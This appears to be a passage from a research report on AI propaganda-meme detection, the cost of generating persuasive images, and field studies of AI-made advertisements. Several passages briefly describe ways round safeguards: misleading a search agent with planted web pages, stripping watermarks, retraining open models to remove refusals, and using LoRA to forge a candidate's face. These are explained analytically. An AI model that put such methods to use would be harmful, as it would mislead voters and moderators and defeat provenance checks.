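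*ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier systems that explained a meme before judging it did worse than models trained simply to answer, and their explanations often named the wrong target or the wrong rule. Mei and colleagues overcame this by training a model on detailed categories, such as who the meme attacks and how, before training it on yes-or-no answers, which give a model very little information about what it should have noticed. Kmainasi and colleagues also added detailed labels, which raised their ArMeme score after imitation from 0.43 to 0.51.

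### Naming the technique

Another approach is to identify the devices a meme uses to persuade. In 2021, Dimitar Dimitrov and colleagues published 950 memes labeled for 22 propaganda techniques, many of which researchers had first defined for news articles. "Daisy" would count as an appeal to fear. The video that set Obama beside Paris Hilton uses transfer, which projects the qualities of one person or symbol onto another. Flag-waving appeals to national pride, as when a poster says that real patriots vote for the candidate. A black-and-white fallacy offers only two choices, such as supporting a war or supporting the enemy.

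SemEval, a series of competitions for language technology, included the task that year. Teams labelled techniques in the text of memes, and then in the text and picture together. A multilingual edition in 2024 arranged the techniques in a hierarchy so that a wrong but related answer could earn partial credit. For example, a system that answers "name calling" when the correct label is "smears" could get some credit for recognising an attack on a person. The winning systems are now out of date, but researchers still use the labels and the partial-credit scoring.

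*UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) used both to test models on Ukrainian wartime memes. The researchers collected 200 memes from Telegram channels and an online archive, and stress that they regard these as grassroots humour, not coordinated propaganda. One meme, labelled as smears and loaded language, shows a monument to "Vladimir Lenin founding Ukraine" and lists its materials as bronze, granite and Alzheimer's. For comparison, the researchers translated the captions of 158 memes from the 2021 dataset into Ukrainian.

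GPT-4.1-mini did best of the four prompted models, with an F1 of 0.613 on the translated memes but only 0.384 on the native ones. Random guesses weighted by label frequency scored 0.376 and 0.256. GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same on the English originals (0.603) as on the translations, so the Ukrainian language was not its main obstacle. For the lower score on native memes, Andrushko and colleagues point to the cultural knowledge these memes require and the large number that use no technique.

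Models handled those plain memes badly. Qwen3-VL-4B tended to find loaded language, slogans or exaggeration in memes that annotators had marked "No Propaganda", much as the models in the previous section overrated how persuasive images are. Adding the picture could make this worse. The F1 score, calculated for each meme and then averaged, fell from 0.388 with text alone to 0.276 with the picture for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, but rose slightly for GPT-4.1-mini, from 0.235 to 0.270.

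The researchers also tested whether the models' explanations reflect what produced their answers. They compared the words each Qwen model listed as most important with the results of layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each word contributed to the output. A little over half of the words the models listed also ranked high by this method. About a third of the words that only the models listed were emotional, compared with 13% of those that ranked high only by relevance propagation. The models may therefore be giving reasons that sound right for a propaganda label, while neutral nouns contribute more to their answers.

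The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The backward method's results depend on technical choices, and here it traced only the text, even when the model had also seen the picture. Unfaithful explanations also don't account for some of the failures. In several wrong answers, both methods identified the same words, but the model matched them to the wrong technique.

### Misread pictures, missing news and missed jokes

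Some errors are perceptual. When Andrushko and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B a transcript of the caption with the picture, its F1 on the translated memes rose from 0.483 to 0.537, so it had probably been misreading some captions. The transcript did not help the 8B version. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), GPT-4o identified the leading candidates in election campaigns' Instagram stories fairly well, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.89. Blurry faces in the background made the face-matching software tested alongside it less accurate.

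Stronger models still make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people do without effort.

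That 73% comes from a general exam limited to questions that at least one model had already failed. The exam requires common sense but no specialist knowledge, whereas memes often depend on culture and news, so perceptual errors probably make up a smaller share of models' mistakes on memes. Still, a model that can't reliably count mugs may miss the small detail that a joke depends on.

Other errors come from a lack of information about the news. *MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme of Donald Trump negotiating tariffs with a penguin in the Oval Office. GPT-4o interpreted it as general satire about trade talks, but it refers to the 10% tariff Trump put on exports from the Heard and McDonald Islands in April 2025. The islands are uninhabited and home to penguins. GPT-4o also identified another meme's resemblance to Leonardo's *Last Supper* but did not connect it with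 the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics.

MemeTrace is an agent that researches memes. It reads the text on the meme and compares the image with 21,305 entries from the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme. If these don't explain the meme, it runs a reverse image search and then searches the web. After each step, GPT-4o judges whether the evidence is sufficient and writes a new query if it isn't, for up to five rounds. The agent then writes a report on the meme's meaning, origin, spread, likely audience and risks.

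Three members of the research team rated reports on 100 memes without knowing which system had written them. MemeTrace averaged 4.84 out of 5, and GPT-4o without search averaged 4.13. GPT-4o could describe what was in a meme but often failed to explain why it was made, which takes outside knowledge. The gap was therefore widest for how informatively the reports explained what the meme was about, where MemeTrace scored 4.92 and GPT-4o scored 3.41. For describing the layout, the scores were 4.93 and 4.49.

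Two outside raters checked 20 of the memes and gave MemeTrace 4.79, GPT-4o with ordinary web search 4.59 and GPT-4o alone 3.96. Ordinary search therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the specialised tools for the rest. A newer model's training data will cover the penguins, but search will still be necessary for news that came out after its training. Searching also means someone could mislead the agent by planting false explanations on web pages.

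Looking up facts does little to help a model that misjudges intent. An ArMeme item uses two wrestlers to compare the long shopping list of a private school with the short one of a state school. The model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained first labelled this propaganda because it misread the joke as an attack on the government. It also made the opposite mistake, treating a meme that mocked a sick child's appearance as acceptable "dark humor". Reinforcement learning corrected both answers, but the examples show why no simple rule about humour would work, since some people use jokes to attack a group and many only want to complain about things like the price of school supplies.

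### Do models favour one party?

A moderation model might also judge one party's memes more harshly than another's. Language models show political leanings in text, though there is much less evidence for images. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on parliamentary motions, compared their votes with those of real parties, and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies.

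In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had a vision-language model, IDEFICS-3, judge 1,000 items from Hateful Memes as each of 60 invented personas. The personas came from the four corners of a political map with left-right and libertarian-authoritarian axes. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners, so the personas' politics made almost no difference. Explicitly labelling them as left-wing or right-wing changed little on these memes but produced a somewhat wider gap on a set of tweets with images, where agreement was about 0.85 within each side and 0.81 between them.

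Hateful Memes may be a poor place to look for partisan bias, because its memes target groups defined by religion, race, sex, disability or nationality. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with several models, again found that personas hardly changed overall accuracy, though they did change how readily a model called something harmful. When the content attacked political groups, models tended to defend their persona's side, but that test used text rather than images.

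Assigning a model a persona shows how much its answers can be shifted, but the model may lean differently without one. *VISTA* (2026) comes closer to measuring that default lean by asking older open models neutral questions about images on topics such as immigration policy. It reports that InternVL2 mainly showed an ideological stance, while Phi-3.5-Vision mainly tended to refuse selectively. A more direct test would give a model versions of the same meme targeting each party and compare its verdicts. None of these studies did that, so it is still unknown whether current models read partisan memes even-handedly.

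### Labellers disagree too

Even-handedness is hard to define when viewers see different things in the same picture. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) draws on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 people in the United States, and concludes that people's political and social position shapes what they see. In *Decoding Visual Sentiment of Political Imagery*, Gasparyan and Sirotkina (2024) trained a model to predict Democrats' and Republicans' reactions to immigration images separately, which improved its accuracy. A dataset with a single "correct" label for each image hides this disagreement, and its labels depend partly on whom the researchers hired to label the images.

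Trained annotators from the same country also disagree. The two native speakers who labelled the Ukrainian memes had an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.404 across techniques. They agreed fairly well on which memes used no technique (0.776), moderately on smears (0.511) and hardly at all on loaded language (0.149). Andrushko and colleagues attribute the last figure to how rarely loaded language occurred. Yet Qwen3-VL-4B overused that label more than any other, even though the annotators' labels gave it the least guidance there.

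As with the persuasiveness ratings, this disagreement limits how high the models can score. On one F1 measure, agreement between the two Ukrainian annotators was only 0.64, while the best model scored 0.38, although the scoring methods differ. A third person settled the annotators' disputes to produce a single set of answers, but the underlying judgements remained just as uncertain.

Individual labels can also look arbitrary. In one ArMeme item, a man in an American-flag headscarf tells his father that he is on his way, and the father, in traditional Arab dress, wishes him a safe journey. The dataset labels this as propaganda. The model's first answer was that the meme was lighthearted and had no propagandistic intent. Many people would have agreed, but later training changed the answer to match the label.

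### What a moderator would see

Even with perfect labels, a classifier that scores well on a test can send reviewers mostly harmless memes, because propaganda is much rarer on most platforms than in a test set. Suppose a hypothetical platform receives 10,000 memes, of which 5% are propaganda, and its classifier catches 80% of the propaganda but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless memes. Reviewers would then receive 400 propaganda memes and 950 harmless ones.

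| Invented example | Propaganda | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

recall = 400/500 = 80%

precision = 400/1,350 = 30%

Seven out of ten flagged memes are harmless, and the classifier misses 100 of the propaganda memes. On a test set that was half propaganda, 89% of the same classifier's flags would have been correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but here there are 19 harmless memes for every propaganda meme, so even a low error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags. For four out of five flags to be correct while the classifier still catches the same share of propaganda, it could wrongly flag only about 1% of harmless memes.

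The best model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained on the Hateful Memes dataset caught 72.9% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. If those rates held on a platform where 5% of memes were hateful, only about 23% of the model's flags would be correct.

*ArPoMeme* (2026) provides a real example with an even rarer target: only 19 of its 549 test memes, or about 3.4%, called on viewers to act. Llama 3.2 flagged every meme, so it found all 19, but only 3.4% of its flags were correct. An Arabic model called AIN found none of the 19 yet had an accuracy of 91.6%, compared with the 96.6% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

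Platforms can reduce the moderator's load by checking flagged memes a second time. Shao and colleagues propose using MemeTrace this way, for cases that a cheaper system can't settle. At their average of about $0.13 and 111 seconds per meme, investigating the 1,350 flagged memes in the invented example would cost around $170 and take 42 hours of processing, which several copies of the agent could share. Investigating all 10,000 would cost about $1,260. Checking only the flagged memes might clear many of the 950 false alarms, but it would not catch the 100 propaganda memes that the classifier had let through.

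## How easily can persuasive images be made at scale?

Making an image can now cost less than checking one. The MemeTrace agent takes about 111 seconds and $0.13 to investigate a meme. Nano Banana 2 Lite, one of Google's image generators, makes an image in four seconds for $0.034, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*. OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its generators, or about 5,000 a second. Most of these images are presumably not meant to persuade anyone, but people who want to persuade can use the same tools. Their main expenses are now the human work around the image and, above all, getting people to see it.

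### From a brief to a finished advertisement

Suppose a small company wants to sell a steel water bottle to commuters. Someone first writes a brief that says what the product is, who should buy it, what it costs and what the advertisement must not promise. A language model can tidy the brief, but only the company can supply the facts about the product, such as whether the bottle leaks.

The next step is to choose a message. A language model can propose dozens of reasons to buy the bottle, with a scene for each, such as a dry laptop bag or an envious colleague. Kim, Han and colleagues built their dataset of persuasive pictures in much this way. A person still has to check the claims, including implicit ones. For example, a picture of steam rising from the bottle on a snowy platform implies that the bottle keeps drinks hot.

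A short program can combine five reasons, ten settings, five visual styles and four kinds of commuter into 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's developer interface returns several images per request, and its guide, *Image generation*, recommends the low quality setting for quick drafts. People who don't program can start from templates such as "Poster" in ChatGPT. They can also share a prompt along with an image, so others can run it with their own photos. That could make a meme format very easy to copy.

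Errors in lettering used to reveal that an image was generated. Nano Banana 2, which Google released in February 2026, should produce legible text for marketing mockups and can translate the words inside an image, according to The Decoder's *Google's Nano Banana 2 brings pro-level image generation to Flash speeds*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that its successor, Nano Banana 2.1, has cleaner typography. OpenAI still warns that its models can have trouble placing text precisely and making it clear. If 2% of the 1,000 bottle advertisements had a wrong digit in the price, 20 would make a false offer. The safest method is to leave a blank area in the picture and add the price with ordinary design software.

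The bottle must also look the same in every picture. Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14 reference images, according to *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google* (Blanco, 2026). *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* (Loupia, 2026) describes it as better at keeping a character's features the same from one picture to the next. OpenAI admits that its models occasionally fail to keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent. A changed cap hardly matters on a cartoon mascot, but a picture of the bottle with a changed cap shows customers a product that doesn't exist.

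Advertisers will often do better to edit a real photograph than to generate a picture from words. OpenAI advertises that developers can change one element, such as the product, the background or a line of copy, while preserving the rest. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes an edit he tried on launch day. He gave the model a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully. The model added a raccoon in a lab coat, but it also added a desk, a mug with OpenAI's logo and three books with legible titles, none of which he had asked for. In an advertisement, someone would have to notice the stray logo and remove it.

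Someone then chooses which images to use. A vision-language model can reject obvious failures, but current models approve too many unpersuasive pictures to make the final choice. A person can catch a sixth finger or an unintended insult, but also has little basis for guessing which of 300 decent pictures will sell the most bottles.

A campaign has to fit an image to each place where it will run. OpenAI's models accept custom dimensions up to 3,840 pixels on a side, but the longer side can be at most three times the shorter. A standard web banner of 728 by 90 pixels is about eight times as wide as it is high, so a designer or a layout program has to build it from parts. Google suggests making stills with Nano Banana 2 Lite and animating them with its video model, Gemini Omni Flash, which adds synchronised sound, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*.

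### The leading generators and their prices

Google and OpenAI replace their image generators every few months. Google launched the first Nano Banana in August 2025 and a Pro version that November, and OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. The current versions are OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, released on September 8, 2026, and Google's Nano Banana 2.1, released on October 6. OpenAI sells its model in two forms, the faster Flare and the more precise Sunburst.

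None of the image models compared here is clearly the best. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared the two models on four tests, from plain generation to combining several reference pictures, and neither won all four. In July, Schwartz's *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete* (2026) found the three companies' models closer than ever, but it used only five prompts. Both comparisons predate Nano Banana 2.1.

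The table gives list prices for one square image of about 1,024 pixels a side, and for a thousand of them.

| Generator | One image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, low quality | $0.006 | $6 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.0336 | $34 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | $0.034 | $34 |
| GPT Image 2, medium quality | $0.053 | $53 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | $67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 | $134 |
| GPT Image 2, high quality | $0.211 | $211 |

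GPT Image 2.5 is missing because OpenAI charges for it by the token, the unit the model generates images in. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists a rate of $30 per million output tokens, the same as for GPT Image 2, but the two models can use different numbers of tokens per image. A high-quality GPT Image 2 picture uses about 7,000 tokens, which cost about 21 cents. Even a GPT Image 2.5 picture that used five times as many would cost about a dollar.

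Reference photographs add little to the cost of making an image with Nano Banana Pro. A reply in *Pricing of nano banana?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives the price as $0.0011 per photograph.

Some AI images are getting cheaper, but OpenAI's high-quality images now cost more. Google halved its price between February and October, and OpenAI's low setting fell from $0.011 with GPT Image 1 to $0.006 with GPT Image 2. OpenAI's high-quality setting fell from $0.167 with GPT Image 1 to $0.133 with GPT Image 1.5, then rose to $0.211 with GPT Image 2.

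### What a thousand versions cost

In practice, a company would generate more pictures than it needs. Suppose it makes 4,000 images of the bottle with Nano Banana 2.1 and keeps the best 1,000. Reviewing them at 15 seconds each would take one person about 17 hours. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of graphic designers at $61,300 a year in May 2024, or $29.47 an hour for a full-time job. Assume the company also pays $10 per thousand views to show the advertisements, which is a plausible price on social media, though real prices vary a lot by country, season and audience.

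| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 4,000 images | 4,000 × $0.0336 | $134 |
| Have a person pick 1,000 of them | 16.7 hours × $29.47 | $491 |
| Have a designer make 1,000 instead | 500 hours × $29.47 | $14,735 |
| Show each version to 1,000 viewers | 1,000,000 views at $10 per thousand | $10,000 |

The designer's figure allows half an hour per version and excludes overheads. Generating the images with AI and sorting them costs about 4% as much. However, hardly anyone paid a designer for 1,000 versions. A small company would have ordered perhaps five, for about $74 on the same assumptions, and AI saves very little money on an order that small. AI instead helps by letting the company try ideas that nobody would have paid a designer to draw.

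Reviewing the 4,000 pictures costs more than three times as much as generating them, and buying a single modest round of views costs 16 times as much as both together. Spending on political advertising is even more skewed toward distribution. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found spending that averages about $470,000 per ad. That would pay for more than two million images at OpenAI's high-quality price, though campaigns often use video, which costs more to make than a still image.

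Cheap images therefore help most when their makers don't have to pay to reach people, as when strangers share a meme. Someone who posts a hundred memes a day needs only one of them to spread.

### Letting clicks choose

Advertisers who pay to show people pictures can find out which ones work, and Meta and Google have built this into their advertising systems. Meta's Advantage+ creative tools can take an advertiser's picture and text and generate new backgrounds, extend the picture to fit other formats, reword the text and produce new variations of the whole image. In June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to automate advertisements fully by the end of 2026, so that a business would supply little more than a product picture and a budget.

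Google's counterpart is Performance Max. The advertiser supplies headlines, descriptions and pictures, or has Google's models generate them, and the system assembles them into advertisements for search results, YouTube, Gmail and other places. Twenty pictures, fifteen headlines and five descriptions give 1,500 combinations.

Both systems then predict who will respond to which version. Meta describes its auction with a formula:

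total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. The ad with the highest total value is shown. Each view produces new data, so a version that people click on gets a higher estimate and appears more often.

The companies don't publish every detail of how they test new versions, but one standard method is Thompson sampling. The program keeps a range of plausible click rates for each version, which starts wide and narrows as views accumulate. To fill each space, it draws a random number from each version's range and shows the version with the highest number. Untested versions have wide ranges, so they sometimes get the highest number and are shown, while versions that people ignore soon stop appearing.

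A program like this could identify the pictures only by number, from 1 to 1,000. If picture 417 wins because it includes a dog, the program doesn't need to detect the dog or explain why commuters like dogs. The generator produces varied pictures and the audience's responses show which ones work, so the loop can find effective images even though vision-language models are poor judges of persuasiveness.

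It can only choose among the versions it has, however, and more versions are not always better. Suppose the true click rates of the bottle advertisements average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The company can afford a million views, divides them equally and then keeps the version with the most clicks. A calculation with normal distributions gives roughly these results:

| Versions tested | Views of each | True click rate of the apparent winner |
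|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.15% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.10% |

With 1,000 versions, the best one is probably very good, with a true click rate of about 1.32%, but the company can't tell which one it is. An average version gets 10 clicks from its 1,000 views, and one of the thousand will probably get about 21 by luck alone. To tell a click rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0% with the reliability researchers usually require, each version needs about 43,000 views. Buying that many views for all 1,000 versions would cost $430,000. Thompson sampling wastes fewer views on bad versions, and testing more versions would make more sense if the pictures differed more. But the cost of views still limits how much anyone gains from nearly free images.

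The data are also weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. In *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025), the marketing researchers Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz point out that platforms show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. Two versions therefore reach different audiences, and a difference in clicks may come from the people instead of the pictures. An advertiser who only wants clicks may not care. A campaign that wants to learn which image changes minds needs random assignment, which this system removes, and it can't assume that people who click on an ad will vote for the candidate. The loop also doesn't check whether an image is accurate, so a picture that makes the bottle look twice its real size will win if people click on it.

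### How people rate generated images and memes

Viewers now rate AI-generated images highly. The largest comparison is *The Power of Generative Marketing* (2025) by Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey. They had seven generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, produce 10,320 images based on 2,400 human-made marketing images. People then gave 254,400 ratings, about 20 per image. The generated images could surpass the human-made ones in quality, realism and aesthetics.

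In a second study, the researchers gave freelancers and generators the same creative briefs. The best synthetic images also did well on creativity, attitudes towards the advertisement and how closely they followed the brief. A weak generator could still lose to a freelancer, but advertisers can choose a strong one, and all seven in the study are now several generations old. Like the persuasiveness scores discussed earlier, these ratings don't measure whether an image changes what people buy.

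Memes depend more on wit than on visual polish. *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), by Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller, compared memes from people working alone, people working with a language model and the model on its own, with groups of 50. The memes were new captions for existing meme pictures, and online raters scored them for humour, creativity and shareability. On average, the model's own memes scored highest on all three measures. People who worked with the model had more ideas for less effort, but their memes were no better on average than those of people working alone.

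The ranking was different among the top-scoring memes. People working alone made the funniest ones, and people working with the model made the most creative and shareable. The model is a good choice for someone who posts only a few memes, because the average matters to them. The top scores matter more to someone who makes hundreds and promotes only the best, and human writers still had an advantage there over the models of the time. The experiment also didn't test inventing a new template, which is harder than captioning a known one.

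### Generators that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that a company runs the generator and can monitor how people use it. OpenAI, for example, may require organisations to verify their identity before using the GPT Image models. It filters both prompts and finished images, and its guide gives a poster humiliating a coworker as an example of a blocked request. It also marks each image's provenance with signed metadata in the C2PA format and an invisible watermark. Such companies can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, though how reliably they refuse political requests is a separate question.

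An open-weight generator removes that point of control. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was the first to become widely popular. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in 2024, and in 2025 Alibaba released Qwen-Image, which was notable for rendering text well in both Chinese and English. Many such models run on a single good graphics card. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can't see the prompts or withdraw the model, and has no log to give an investigator who finds a fake photograph. Users can also remove any trained refusals by training the model further.

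The watermarks and metadata that identify AI-generated images are also fragile. The original Stable Diffusion code added an invisible watermark after the image was finished, so a user could disable it by deleting one line of code. Developers can instead train a watermark into the generator itself, which makes it harder to remove, though further training can weaken it. Images from OpenAI and Google carry metadata, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

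Users can also train an open model on a few photographs of a particular person or product, using a technique usually called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It takes little computing power and adjusts only a small set of added numbers, leaving the original weights unchanged. The bottle company could use it to get the cap right every time, and a forger could use it to get a local candidate's face right in fake pictures.

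People also have ordinary reasons to prefer these models. A firm may want to keep an unreleased product off other companies' servers, and a cartoonist may want to avoid a filter that wrongly flags satire as harassment. A downloaded model also stays the same, which researchers need if they want to repeat an experiment. Google, by contrast, could switch off Nano Banana 2 from October 29, 2026, according to Blanco, less than a month after its successor appeared.

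Open models remove the provider that could refuse a request, which matters more than the savings, since hosted models already charge only a few cents per image. An advertiser who uses an open model must still pass Meta's or Google's advertising review to buy an audience there. Someone who posts the image from an ordinary account faces no check before it appears, but has to rely on other people to spread it.

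## Do AI-made advertisements sell, and when do they deceive buyers?

Most field experiments on AI-made advertisements measure clicks rather than sales. AI-made still images get about as many clicks as human-made ones, and sometimes many more when someone picks the best of many images. In the one large comparison of AI-made films discussed here, the films did worse than the human originals. Very few studies have tracked purchases, and their results are inconclusive.

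### Ten brands, two films each

For the film comparison, researchers at the market research company Ipsos and Syracuse University took 30-second advertisements from ten major brands and made an AI counterpart to each (Ipsos, *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem*, 2026). Google's Gemini wrote a brief that could have produced the original advertisement, then wrote a new concept as a list of shots. OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, turned the list into a film. Nobody edited the films, but the researchers ran the generator again when it produced disfigured people or strange movements.

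Ipsos showed the 20 advertisements to 3,000 US consumers in a distracting setting meant to resemble ordinary viewing. The human-made ads scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales effect and 17% higher on an index of long-term brand strength. This means the AI-made ads scored about 12% and 15% lower (1/1.14 = 0.88 and 1/1.17 = 0.85). Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, slightly overstates the gaps by reporting that the AI-made ads were 14% and 17% weaker.

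Only 25% of people who saw an AI-made advertisement were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Still, viewers found the human-made advertisements more entertaining (55% compared with 48%) and more unique (52% compared with 47%).

Both indexes forecast sales and brand strength from viewers' responses. Ipsos reports checking its forecasts against sales data more than 1,000 times. It also sells this kind of testing, so a finding that cheap advertisements look fine but underperform suits its business. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but with only ten pairs of advertisements, a single outstanding film can move the average, however many people watch.

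The human-made holiday advertisement for the pet supplier Chewy, a sentimental story, was the most effective of the 20 films, and its AI counterpart was average. The AI version of a Fiat advertisement, whose brief called for defiance and humor, was among the least emotionally stirring. AI did well for Febreze and Herbal Essences, where the film only had to show a problem, a product that solves it and a reason to believe that it works. Both Cheerios versions ranked near the top of Ipsos's database. Ipsos credits the brief's message that the cereal helps keep your heart healthy so that you can be there for the people who need you.

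The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage. Agencies usually reject weaker ideas over several rounds before they finish an advertisement, whereas Sora 2 worked from a brief that another model had guessed and only had to produce something acceptable. The result indicates what a company would get if it automated the whole job, but a good director using Sora 2 might do much better.

### Clicks on still images

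In *The power of generative marketing*, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey followed their large rating study with a small test on Meta's advertising platform. A company that teaches online marketing chose a stock photograph of two hands joining puzzle pieces at sunset. Seven image generators each made one version from a written description of the photograph. The researchers spent about $50 on each AI picture and about $100 on the photograph, which ran in both halves of the test.

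DALL-E 3's picture received 133 clicks from 16,579 views, a rate of 0.80%. The photograph in the same half of the test received 98 clicks from 18,531 views, or 0.53%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the fact that seven AI pictures were tested. None of the other six clearly beat the photograph, and their rates ran from 0.40% to 0.54%. Because the test used only one picture per generator, it can't show whether DALL-E 3 generally makes better advertisements or just made one good picture. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the picture's first-person view helped people imagine holding the pieces.

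Their earlier comparison with freelancers also gives some reason for caution about sales. On seven-point scales, people rated DALL-E 3's advertisements 0.42 points higher than the freelancers' for creativity, and their attitude to the advertisements was 0.38 points more favourable. Their stated intention to buy was effectively the same, with a difference of 0.01 points.

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, used advertisements that companies were already running. The researchers worked with Taboola, a network that places advertisements on news sites and gave its customers a free image generator in 2023. Companies that tried the generator may have differed from those that didn't, so the researchers kept only campaigns in which the same advertiser had created both AI-made and human-made images on the same day. This left 4,633 advertisements from 202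 advertisers. Overall, the AI images had a click rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for the human-made ones. However, some campaigns attract more clicks than others whatever the image, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared AI images only with human-made ones from the same campaign and day. With other features of the advertisements held constant, the AI images had about 4% lower odds of a click, but the data fit anything from 13% lower to 6% higher.

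The average combined AI images that looked artificial with those that didn't, and their click rates differed. Five online workers judged whether each picture was human-made or AI-generated. The table shows average click rates.

| | Judged human-made or uncertain | Judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Exner and colleagues conclude that AI images outperform human-made ones if they don't look like AI. But human-made pictures that looked artificial also did badly, so some of the artificial-looking pictures may have done badly because they were garish. Workers tended to suspect AI when the colours were strong, and to trust attractive pictures and large faces, both of which the generator produced more often than people did. The workers also judged 25% of the human-made images to be AI-generated. The 25% in the Ipsos study is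 therefore even weaker evidence that viewers detected AI, since a similar share might have suspected a human-made film.

Taboola's customers used Stable Diffusion 2, which is now very old. A later presentation of the research by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, also called *AI in disguise*, reports that pictures from newer generators still vary in how artificial they look.

The strongest result in favour of having AI create the whole advertisement comes from researchers at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that advertisements created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, while human designs modified by AI showed no significant gain. The researchers' explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, is that an AI model editing an existing picture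 has to fit its changes into it, and viewers find the result less realistic. A model that starts from nothing can make the composition, colours and perspective suit one another.

Disclosing the use of AI had a larger effect than using it. Click rates for advertisements labelled as AI-made were about 31.5% lower than for unlabelled human-made ones. Yet most people in the Ipsos study said that learning an advertisement was AI-made did not affect their opinion of the brand, according to Greenwood. These findings are compatible because someone may think no worse of a brand and still not click on its advertisement. Experiments on tailoring also show that people are poor at predicting their own reactions to advertisements.

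### Why the results differ

| Study | Advertisement | How the AI version came about | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Film | One acceptable film per brand | 12% lower predicted sales effect |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Still image | One picture from each of seven generators | 24% fewer to 52% more clicks per view |
| Exner and colleagues | Still image | Advertisers picked from the generator's suggestions | No clear difference in clicks |
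| NYU Stern | Still image | AI created the whole advertisement | Up to 19% more clicks |

AI can fail in more ways in a film than in a banner, because the people in a film have to move and eat convincingly and the story has to make sense. A banner needs one good picture that someone will glance at on the way to a news article. Most of the Taboola campaigns were also meant to get an immediate response, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and AI did best with direct offers in the Ipsos films.

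The measures differ too. People can click on a strange or striking picture without remembering the brand, and a good story may make them fond of a company without leading them to click. The Chewy film might well have drawn fewer clicks than a picture of discounted dog food.

Choosing pictures that people click on probably explains part of the advantage AI-made ads can have. *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (INFORMS, 2026) describes a live Instagram test for an outdoor-activities company. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura used a system that learned from field tests which generated backgrounds people clicked on, and the company vetted the pictures against its brand standards. The chosen pictures had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. AI pictures optimised only for beauty reached 0.78%, so most of the advantage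 over the designer appeared only when the system selected for clicks.

Eighteen months later, the system had not been retrained, and its pictures got 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's new human-made campaign. The lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%. The company's designers may have improved, or the system's knowledge of its audience may have become outdated. The first test may also have overstated the gain, as often happens when a test is used to pick a winner.

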